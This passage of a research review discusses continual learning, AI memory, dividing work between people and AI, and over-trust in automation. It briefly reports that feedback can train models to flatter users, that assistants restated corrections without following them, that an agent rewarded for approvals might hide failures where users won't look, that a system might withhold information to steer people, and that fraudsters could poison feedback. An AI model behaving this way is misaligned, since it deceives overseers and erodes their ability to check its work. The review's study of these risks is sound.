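5. After many repetitions, the weights that ordinary invoices depend on have moved too far, and the model makes mistakes on work it used to do well.

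*CLaaS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models on feedback from deployment, cites research on the problem from as early as 1989 and a more recent finding that larger language models forget more.

A well-known remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

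Here L_new is the loss on the new examples, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after the earlier training. Fᵢ is an estimate, based on the old data, of how strongly the model's answers depend on that weight. The developer chooses λ, which sets the importance of protecting old skills relative to learning new ones.

Suppose λ is 1 and training moves two weights by 0.2 each. If the first weight mattered a lot for earlier tasks (F = 10), the penalty for moving it is ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2. If the second hardly mattered (F = 0.1), its penalty is 0.002. Training therefore tends to fit the new examples by changing weights that mattered little for earlier tasks.

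This works less well when old and new tasks need the same weights to take different values. A high λ then blocks the new skill, and a low one allows forgetting. The van rule creates a more basic conflict, because the correct treatment of the same invoice differs between this firm and others. A shared model can't learn both treatments unless its context identifies the firm.

Developers have two other common remedies. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, so that the loss rises if the model forgets them. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which a provider could keep separately for each firm. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) cites evidence that models trained with adapters forget less than fully retrained models but also learn less.

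### What continual learning can do so far

These methods can work well when the training data contains reliable answers. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. The model had to learn each new configuration without forgetting older ones still in operation, and keeping all the old sensor data was often impractical. Continual learning reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on new data and a separate model for each configuration.

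In maintenance, a company normally finds out whether a machine broke down, but an assistant often has only the user's reaction to learn from. Kongsilp studied this with two small language models, of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, that worked for simulated users. The models attempted 30 tasks a day and trained an adapter each night on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp ran the experiment 127 times with different judges, for between 14 days and a year each time.

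When the models judged their own work, they improved for a while and then got worse. Kongsilp also trained a separate program to judge the work from users' reactions. One version counted polite resignation as success, and three of its five runs on online shopping tasks collapsed after the first night of training. The next version counted only clear verdicts. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes. But it produced few lessons, and by day 60 its models were no better than those that judged their own work.

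Across 97 two-week runs on the shopping tasks, the more failures among the lessons, the worse the model ended up (rank correlation −0.81). So a few wrong lessons can matter more than many right ones.

In another test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed their task. The program interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which customers had thanked the assistant. These customers over-trusted the assistant, and their thanks taught it to repeat its mistakes. Feedback can also teach a model to please users at the expense of accuracy.

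Larger models might judge their own work better than these small ones, and real customers may react differently from simulated ones. But no model can learn from a customer's reaction what the customer doesn't know. The accountant is a much better teacher, because she knows the rule and can see where the assistant booked the invoice. The model might learn more if the interface let her correct its reasons as well as its answers. Weight updates therefore look most promising where experts check the results, as they do in Fusion.

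### Why developers freeze their models

Developers also have good reasons not to let a deployed model's weights change. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) notes that changing them requires training equipment, risks catastrophic forgetting, and calls for a new round of evaluation and safety tests for every update.

The strongest reason to freeze a deployed model is probably that further training would require new tests. A developer who tests a model in March knows how that version behaves. If the model then trains every night, separately for each customer, by April there may be thousands of versions that nobody has tested. Freezing also helps users, since an accountant who has learned where the model fails can rely on that knowledge until the next release.

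Training on customers' data also threatens their privacy. The accountant's invoices contain names and prices, and a shared model trained on them might reproduce these details for someone else. Removing information from a model's weights is also much harder than deleting a note. Kongsilp's models are small enough to train on the user's device, which keeps the data there, but they lack the abilities of a large model.

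Some users would also deliberately teach a model the wrong things. A fraudster could pose as an accountant and repeatedly "correct" the assistant until it approved invoices from a fake supplier. The fraudster could corrupt stored notes in the same way, but an auditor can at least read them.

Freezing a model's weights also costs the provider less. It can run one set of weights for many customers at once, while separate versions each have to be trained, stored and tested. Small adapters take up little space, but each still needs testing.

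A provider can still store the accountant's rule in a note. Memory systems of this kind are meant to give users some of the benefits of learning while the weights stay fixed.

### Whether memory already counts as learning

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could work like learning on the job, even without a breakthrough in updating weights. In a debate on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, participants disagree about whether this would be "real" continual learning. One asks why it wouldn't count if the system could fill its database with the knowledge of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet.

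Patel's saxophone example shows the limits of written notes, since nobody learns an instrument from a description. But it applies less well to some other skills. Accountants routinely work from written manuals, and the van rule fits in two sentences.

Memory can also satisfy the machine's side of the strict definition of mutual learning, because that definition doesn't require the machine to store what it learns in its weights. A frozen model with a memory could therefore count as learning if its notes make it better at the shared task. Researchers would need to test separately whether it applies a correction to new cases, because a model that can't do this could still repeat a stored answer. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* proposes such tests, including whether a system can combine a new fact with what it already knew and use the new fact when nobody mentions it directly.

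Tablan and colleagues report some of the best results for memory. They tested Spark, a memory system made by the company they work for, on 97 simulated banking tasks. The agent attempted each task four times and could always search about 700 policy documents. After a failed attempt, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for later use. With this memory, the open-weights model Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved before. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, succeeded in 39.7% of attempts, up from 24.8%.

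These gains are real, but the agent saw each task again after receiving its solution. The experiment mainly shows that an agent can use a correction when the same problem returns, as if the assistant were given the same clutch invoice again. The corrections in the experiment were also always right and complete, unlike many that users give.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested whether corrections carry over to different tasks. From real transcripts of people working with coding assistants, they collected preferences such as cleaning up temporary files, and wrote 19 new tasks with 29 checks of whether an assistant respected them. Averaged over six models, the results were:

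| How the assistant received past corrections | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 31.6% |
| Through Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| All rules in its context | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules in its context | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit criteria, and checks of its work | 70.1% |

Assistants broke almost half the rules they had in front of them, so finding the right note is only part of the problem. Some acknowledged a correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then didn't follow it. This could easily cause over-trust. If the assistant tells the accountant that it will charge van repairs to projects from now on, she may stop checking how it records them.

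Software that checks an assistant's work helps a lot, at least for rules precise enough to check. Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, which turns corrections into such checks, and tested it with simulated users. On new tasks in the ClawArena test, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 93.0% of users' preferences with the memory system Mem0 and 39.2% with TellOnce. In travel planning, it violated 47.5% with Mem0 and 12.6% with TellOnce. This is clear progress, but a firm that needs every invoice handled correctly would still need someone to check them.

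Assistants also often fail to use what they have stored when nobody asks for it. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied 40 people who talked to an AI diary companion over four months, and identified 72 moments when users referred to earlier conversations or tested the companion's memory. With all earlier conversations in its context, GPT-4.1-mini, the model behind the companion, answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts, but its normal replies mentioned only 7.9% of those facts.

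The 7.9% figure overstates the problem, because a good reply doesn't need to mention every fact. A fairer measure is whether the reply showed any memory of the topic, which it did in 22.2% of cases. Newer models do better. With only a summary of past conversations, GPT-5.5 showed memory of the topic in 53.4% of cases, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Giving either model more of the earlier text did not reliably help.

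Remembering a user's taste in music is also learning about the partner, so it wouldn't meet the strict definition anyway. But the accountant depends on the same ability, because when she uploads a windscreen invoice without asking about the rule for vans, the assistant has to recognise that the rule applies.

Using memory more often isn't always better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own questions, generated with and without their stored memories. They did not consistently prefer the answers that used memories, and they judged heavier personalisation less favourably. Automatic judges preferred the answers that used memories more often than the people did, so a developer who relied on such judges could make an assistant more personal than its users want.

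Stored corrections can also go wrong over time. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) tests repairs for four kinds of fault, each of which could affect the van rule. The firm may change the rule while the old note remains, or the assistant may apply another client's rule. A summary may drop the exception for idle vans, or an attacker may plant a false rule. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory that records how a user's preferences change and what the user has asked it to forget, which should help with outdated notes. The accountant can find many of these faults by reading the notes, but she has to check how the assistant books new repairs to see whether it follows them.

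## The view that dividing the work well matters more than mutual learning

The firm with the unusual rule about van repairs can send every van repair to the accountant and let its assistant book everything else, which is simpler than teaching the assistant the rule. Neither has to learn anything, and the repairs still end up in the right account.

On this view, good results depend on giving each case to whoever handles it better. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue that a combination can beat both partners if people are better at some parts of a task, AI is better at others, and the process sends each part to the right one; they do not list learning as a condition.

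A firm can divide the work from the first day, even with a frozen model, whereas co-learning takes repeated practice and did not clearly improve teamwork in the rescue experiments. Dividing the work can also prevent some over-reliance, because an accountant who never sees the assistant's answer about a van repair can't accept a wrong one. But a bad division can hide mistakes, because nobody may be checking the invoices that the assistant handles.

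### The arithmetic of complementarity

Suppose the accountant and the assistant each judge whether suspicious invoices are genuine or fake. She is right 80% of the time and the assistant 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. On average, 100 invoices then divide as follows:

- Both are right: 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%
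- Only the accountant is right: 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%
- Only the assistant is right: 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%
- Both are wrong: 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%

At least one of them is right about 97 invoices, so the pair can get at most 97 right by choosing between their answers. They disagree on 29 invoices. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right about each of those 29, and the pair's accuracy depends on how often they choose the right answer.

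Tossing a coin to settle the 29 disagreements gets half of them right, for an overall accuracy of 68 + 14.5 = 82.5%, which is worse than the assistant alone. Always siding with the assistant gets 17 right and gives 85%, which is no improvement. To beat the assistant, the accountant has to get more than 17 of the 29 right, or about 59%. If she always kept to her own opinion, she would get only 12 right, or 41%. She therefore needs some way to tell when the assistant is likely to be wrong.

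*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given task and set of cases. By that standard, a pair that reaches 86% and a pair that reaches 97% both achieve complementarity. But one extra correct invoice in 100 may not be worth the accountant's time.

Real errors are rarely independent, since a skilful forgery can fool both judges. The next table keeps their accuracies at 80% and 85% and changes only how often both are wrong:

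| Both wrong | At least one right | They disagree | Disagreements they must settle correctly to match the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (independent errors) | 97% | 29% | 59% |
| 8% | 92% | 19% | 63% |
| 12% | 88% | 11% | 73% |
| 15% | 85% | 5% | 100% |

Shared errors lower the best possible result and make it harder to do better than the assistant alone. In the last row, the accountant is wrong whenever the assistant is, so she can't correct any of its mistakes. Shared errors also make agreement between the two weaker evidence that an answer is right, though people may count it as independent support.

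Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much human and model errors overlap on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including questions about whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. They chose datasets on which both people and models make mistakes. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, either the committee or Sonnet, or both, would have been right on about 87% of the questions, but the actual figure was 78.0%.

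There was still a lot to gain, because people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. People's errors were also less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). A person may therefore be a more useful second judge than another model of similar accuracy.

Showing people the AI's answers can reduce this advantage. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, but committees that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a causal effect. Still, accuracy fell similarly with Gemini, which supports letting people judge some cases without seeing the AI's answer.

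### Learning to defer

A firm can separate van repair invoices from other invoices with a simple rule, but many useful ways of dividing work are harder to write as rules. Developers can instead use a method called learning to defer, in which they train a model to decide when to answer and when to pass the case to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, is an early paper on the method.

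The training needs past cases with the correct answer and the person's own answer. In its simplest form, the objective is to minimise the total cost of two kinds of case:

- If the model answers, the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
- If the model passes the case on, the cost is 1 if the person is wrong and 0 if she is right, plus a fixed charge c for her time.

The model should therefore pass a case to the person when its own chance of error is greater than the person's plus c. Suppose c is 0.05. For an invoice in Polish, the assistant has a 30% chance of being wrong and the accountant, who reads Polish, has a 10% chance. The expected loss is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 if the assistant passes the invoice on and 0.30 if it answers, so it should pass it on. For a badly blurred scan, the assistant has a 45% chance of being wrong and the accountant has a 50% chance. The assistant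 should answer this one itself, even though it is less sure of its answer than it was for the Polish invoice.

A simple system can hand a blurred scan to a person without taking account of that person's accuracy. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) distinguishes several related methods. In selective prediction, a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. Algorithmic triage gives those cases to a person, and learning under triage trains the system to choose between the person and the model. Only a system that takes account of the person's accuracy can avoid handing over cases that the person would handle worse than the model.

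One experiment shows that even the simpler method can work well. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI fact-checker judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. The researchers ran the fact-checker repeatedly on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. They then gave people the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower.

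The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences, and people were right on 71.3%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly. When people could also see the AI's search results and selected evidence, but not its verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain is probably overstated. But a range of thresholds below 74% also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

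Shi, Jain and colleagues had much less success with a wider range of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked, for each combination, the routing method that did best on the test questions, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The difference probably comes from how well confidence identified mistakes. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the people. Jain and colleagues also built their fact-checker for one kind of task, while Shi and colleagues fitted their routing rules to several kinds at once and used them on some new kinds.

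These results favour dividing the work within a narrow, well-tested task. They also show a weakness in the view, because people and models can have very different strengths without anyone knowing in advance whether to ask a person or a model.

### What the syntheses found

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and included only experiments that tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, providing 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

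The effect sizes are in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of −0.23 means the human-AI combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below what it was compared with.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
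| – in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them looked more promising for creating content than for making decisions, and the difference was statistically significant. But the gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 effect sizes.

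The last two rows suggest why combinations fail. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. In one experiment they cite, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. If their errors were independent, people had to settle about 69% of their disagreements with the AI correctly to match its accuracy, and they settled about 60% correctly. With photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate and the AI was again 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%.

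This is strong evidence against giving a person advice on every case and expecting the pair to excel. It is much weaker evidence that dividing the work would do better, because only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a substantial loss to a large gain.

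Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since examined generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find experiments and extract their results. The October 2026 edition covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner (g = −0.35). Generative AI has not made combinations better than the best partner on average, though in 2024 the researchers had hoped it would bring gains in creative work.

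The newer analysis more directly supports dividing the work. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed better results, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two partners. However, researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks that are easy to divide, which would produce the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They treat these differences as descriptive and call for controlled experiments.

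The comparison with the better partner also rests on 171 of the effect sizes, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Automation adds some uncertainty, since a second AI system agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to −0.20.

A human-AI team does not always need to outperform the better of the two working alone. The law may require a person to decide, and a person who makes more mistakes overall than the AI may still catch the rare ones that do the most harm. A hospital might sensibly accept slightly lower average accuracy to avoid missing a few cancers.

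### Advice only when it is likely to help

Where a person has to make every decision, a system can still divide the work by controlling when it gives advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested this with 1,096 online workers. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes.

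The workers always made a first estimate without help. The researchers had trained a program on 6,250 earlier human estimates to predict when a risk algorithm would be more accurate than the person. If the program predicted that the algorithm would be more accurate, the worker saw the algorithm's estimate and could change their own.

There were five conditions. The score is 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 30% for someone who did nothing wrong scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

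| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Final score | First estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.5% |
| At random, in about 30% of cases | 0.755 | 56.8% |
| In every case | 0.770 | 58.0% |
| When the trained program expected it to help | 0.781 | 62.5% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 60.6% |

The trained program gave advice in 37% of cases, and its choice to advise or not was correct 74.1% of the time. Workers who received this selective advice did better than those who always saw the estimate, and about as well as the algorithm. They scored higher than the algorithm on a measure that doesn't square the errors, and lower on the measure in the table. The last condition relied on knowing the outcomes, so it is impossible in practice, but it shows how much a better program could add.

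If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, workers with selective advice missed more of the defendants who broke their release terms than workers who always saw the estimate (51.4% against 41.8%). But they also wrongly labelled fewer harmless defendants as high risk (22.9% against 38.0%). Whether selective advice is an improvement depends on how one weighs needless detention against missed risks.

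The wording of the advice may explain part of the benefit. The selective program told workers that their estimate probably had a high error, while workers who saw advice at random or in every case saw only the algorithm's estimate. Giving advice less often may also have helped, since among workers who got advice at random, those who received it less often tended to follow it more.

The experiment matters for mutual learning because workers' first estimates, made before any advice, also improved relative to the algorithm's. This improvement grew significantly over the 50 cases only in the two conditions with well-chosen advice. Workers didn't improve just by copying, since those who saw the algorithm's estimate every time gave first estimates closest to it but matched or beat its accuracy less often than workers with selective advice.

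Workers with selective advice also kept a useful habit of sometimes putting the risk at zero, which the algorithm never did. People without advice did so in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The share fell to about 2% with constant advice but stayed at 11% with selective advice. Well-timed advice may therefore preserve the differences between people and AI that complementarity requires.

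The evidence of learning is modest, though. Measured against what the defendants actually did, first estimates were better in both conditions with well-chosen advice than without advice, but only the impossible program produced consistent improvement over time. The workers were not judges, and each took part for about 20 minutes. The learning was also one-way, because the algorithm learned nothing.

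Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, show mathematically that dividing the work to get the best decisions now can conflict with teaching. In their model, an algorithm chooses which facts a person considers. It can highlight facts she already understands, which gives better decisions today, or more informative facts that she will misjudge until she learns their importance. The algorithm favors the informative facts more when it gives more weight to future decisions and when she learns faster. A system built only for immediate accuracy may therefore leave her less capable than she could become.

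### How a good division goes stale

The most serious objection to a fixed division of work is that both partners change. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who relies heavily on a coding assistant, checks its work more carefully after some errors, and relaxes again once it proves reliable. The division that suits her may therefore change within a few weeks.

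They propose training AI on the results of a series of interactions instead of single answers. This could reward the AI for asking a clarifying question that might annoy the programmer at the time but lead to better code later. They would also measure complementarity at each step, given everything the programmer and the AI have done so far.

A person's involvement can go from helpful to harmful when the assistant improves. Suppose the accountant settles 65% of her disagreements with the assistant correctly. If the assistant is 85% accurate and their errors are independent, the pair gets about 87% of invoices right, which is better than the assistant alone. If a new release raises the assistant's accuracy to 92%, they disagree about fewer invoices, and she would have to settle 74% of those disagreements correctly for the pair to match the assistant alone. At her old rate, the pair gets only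 about 90% right, so her involvement now makes the results worse even though her own skill hasn't changed.

People's abilities also change. When Jain and colleagues repeated their fact-checking experiment with a more practised group, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI according to the AI's confidence was still more accurate than either alone, at 90.3%. But the AI's evidence no longer helped people significantly, and showing them its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

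Chen and colleagues also reply to the argument that complementarity depends on workflow design and not on how developers train models. They point out that a model's behaviour changes what people check and delegate, so the workflow partly depends on the model. That is plausible, but their paper draws on a two-day workshop with 70 researchers and contains no experiment, so it can't show that the training they propose would work better than regularly revising the workflow. They also accept that a system trained for long-term results might learn to withhold information to steer people's behaviour.

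A firm could deal with much of the problem more simply by retesting the division of work whenever a new model is released, since deployed models usually change only then. It also needs regular checks between releases, because fraudsters change their methods and the accountant gains experience, or loses skill on the cases she no longer handles.

For these checks, both partners should judge a random sample of invoices without seeing each other's answers. Otherwise the firm sees the accountant's results only on the invoices it sends her, and can't tell whether she would now do better on the ones the assistant keeps. The checks take extra work, and someone has to establish the right answers. Whoever divides the work has to keep learning about both partners, even though the partners don't have to learn from each other.

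## The view that over-trust is what a usually reliable system produces

A firm that divides its invoices between an accountant and an assistant still needs someone to notice when the assistant makes a mistake. Automation researchers have doubted for more than forty years that people can do this well. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) agreed with earlier writers that giving people and machines the tasks each does best was not enough, because automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

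On this view, even careful, informed users can over-trust a system that is nearly always right. Its reliability gives them good reasons to stop checking it, and those reasons look just as good when it is wrong.

### From control rooms to AI agents

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls did the routine work and an operator took over when something went wrong. Designers who thought operators unreliable tried to remove them, but still left them the tasks nobody knew how to automate. One of these was monitoring the controls to judge whether they were working properly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The controls had been installed because they did the job better than the operator, and the computer took more factors into account, and worked faster, than a person could follow.

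Taking over from an automatic system was also hard. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching lacks that feel when the alarm sounds, and may also be out of practice. Automatic controls could hide a fault by compensating for it until it was too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, which brittle AI systems don't do. Her final irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need someone to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

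Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) set out the terms "misuse" and "disuse", which Lee and See later adopted. It also described "abuse", in which designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without proper regard for how it will affect people's performance. Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can lead operators to rely on a system too much or too little. A mistake that looks like the operator's fault may therefore have begun with the design of her job. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the academic Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which describes how the nearest person can take the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

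Lee and See give the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they describe some paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies remained.

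*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions, judging their accuracy and foreseeing their consequences, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them. After enough requests for permission, she stops looking closely at what she approves, which researchers call approval fatigue. She also loses track of the work because she is no longer doing it, and may lose some of the skill she needs to judge it.

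They also warn that if developers count each approval as a success and train the agent on it, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that a tired person will approve. An agent that can predict what its user won't inspect could also confine its failures to those parts of its work.

This position paper offers an argument and a review of research but no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from developers describing their own boredom, and some from studies of chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise mid-plan. That explains why agents are harder to supervise, but people might still learn which few actions deserve their attention. Their other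 reply, that agents are changing faster than people can adapt, seems stronger, because a user who has just worked out where one agent fails may have to start again with the next.

### How attention fades

Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies, which found that even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor instead, but somebody has to notice when it breaks. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

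An accountant who checks invoices has a similar problem. If the assistant gets 2% of them wrong and the errors occur independently, a batch of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no errors. After several error-free batches, reading the next one closely seems like a waste of time. Parasuraman and Riley list a system's reliability and consistency, along with workload, among the factors that affect how people monitor it.

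The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to approving invoices, because each invoice requires a decision and watching a steady dial doesn't. But a person can approve invoices as mechanically as she can copy numbers into a log.

It is not always clear whether a person stopped paying attention or was watching and trusted the machine anyway. The Straits Times describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Some of them may have seen the object and expected the car to stop. A louder alarm would help a driver who had stopped watching, but perhaps not one who believed the car would handle the situation.

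### When it makes sense to skip a check

Even an alert user has to decide whether a check is worth her time. It is worth it if

p × c × L > k

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, c is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss from an error that nobody catches, and k is the cost of the check.

Suppose an undetected mistake on an invoice takes 40 minutes to put right later. A check takes one minute and catches 90% of mistakes. The assistant makes few mistakes on routine invoices and many on unusual ones:

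| | Routine invoice | Unusual invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 2% | 30% |
| Expected saving from a check | 0.02 × 0.9 × 40 = 0.72 minutes | 0.30 × 0.9 × 40 = 10.8 minutes |
| Cost of the check | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

Checking saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above about 2.8%. An accountant who has seen only routine invoices will estimate that chance at 2% and skip every check. She is right about the routine invoices, but when an unusual one arrives, she skips that check too and loses almost ten minutes on average.

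Knowing the assistant's overall error rate wouldn't save her. Suppose that 20 of the next 1,000 invoices are unusual. The average error rate is then 2.56%, still too low to justify checking everything. Her choices compare like this:

| What she checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| All 1,000 invoices | 1,000 | 102 | 1,102 |
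| Only the 20 unusual invoices | 20 | 808 | 828 |

Checking everything is the worst of the three options. The best option depends on recognising the unusual invoices, which requires a good mental model of where the assistant fails. She builds that model slowly from experience, because the assistant still gets about 14 of the 20 unusual invoices right. If she has stopped checking, she learns about the other six only when they cause trouble later, and she may not connect the trouble with the assistant.

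The example shows the difference between over-trust and over-reliance. When she skips checking a routine invoice that happens to be wrong, she over-relies on the assistant, but her belief about its reliability is correct and her decision was sensible. When she skips checking an unusual one because she wrongly thinks the risk of an error is 2%, she over-trusts it. Researchers who only count how often people accept wrong answers can't distinguish the two cases.

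Whether a check is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm a missed error would do. If a missed error wastes four hours, checking a routine invoice saves 4.32 minutes on average and is clearly worthwhile, so the rule doesn't justify skipping checks on prescriptions. The person who does the checking may also not be the one who suffers from a mistake. A clerk with a target of 200 invoices a day loses time whenever she checks one, but the customer has to deal with any wrong bill she misses.

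Agents change the calculation mainly because their work takes longer to check. If it takes 15 minutes to trace what an agent did, even a 30% chance of a 40-minute loss doesn't justify a full review, which would save only 10.8 minutes on average. People then look for quicker checks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documents the trade-offs software developers face when supervising agents and the rules of thumb they use to manage them. Mitchell and colleagues describe two such rules among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both rules save a great deal of time, but developers who rely on them miss actions that depart from the plan and faults that the tests don't cover.

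### Fluent wording and trust from other tasks

Users can't directly see how likely an answer is to be wrong, so they have to estimate it from other cues. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. People have understandably relied on these cues all their lives, since a person who explains a tax rule clearly and gives references has usually studied it. But a language model can write just as smoothly about a rule it has invented, so the cues are much less useful for judging its answers.

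A chatbot also removes a common reason for doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) notes that a web search may turn up sources that contradict each other, while a language model gives one decisive answer. A user who sees two different figures for a tax threshold knows at least one is wrong, but if she sees only one, she has to think to question it herself.

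People also carry trust from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones. Mitchell and colleagues describe an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in a programming language new to her. The agent may have worked well for her in languages she knows, where she could also catch its mistakes. In the new language it may make more mistakes and she will catch fewer, though what she sees on her screen may look the same.

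MIT News summarises a study in which highly skilled workers performed 40% better when they used AI within the limits of its abilities, while over-reliance on it led to a 19% drop. Those figures don't show why the workers over-relied on it, but trust carried over from easier tasks would produce this pattern.

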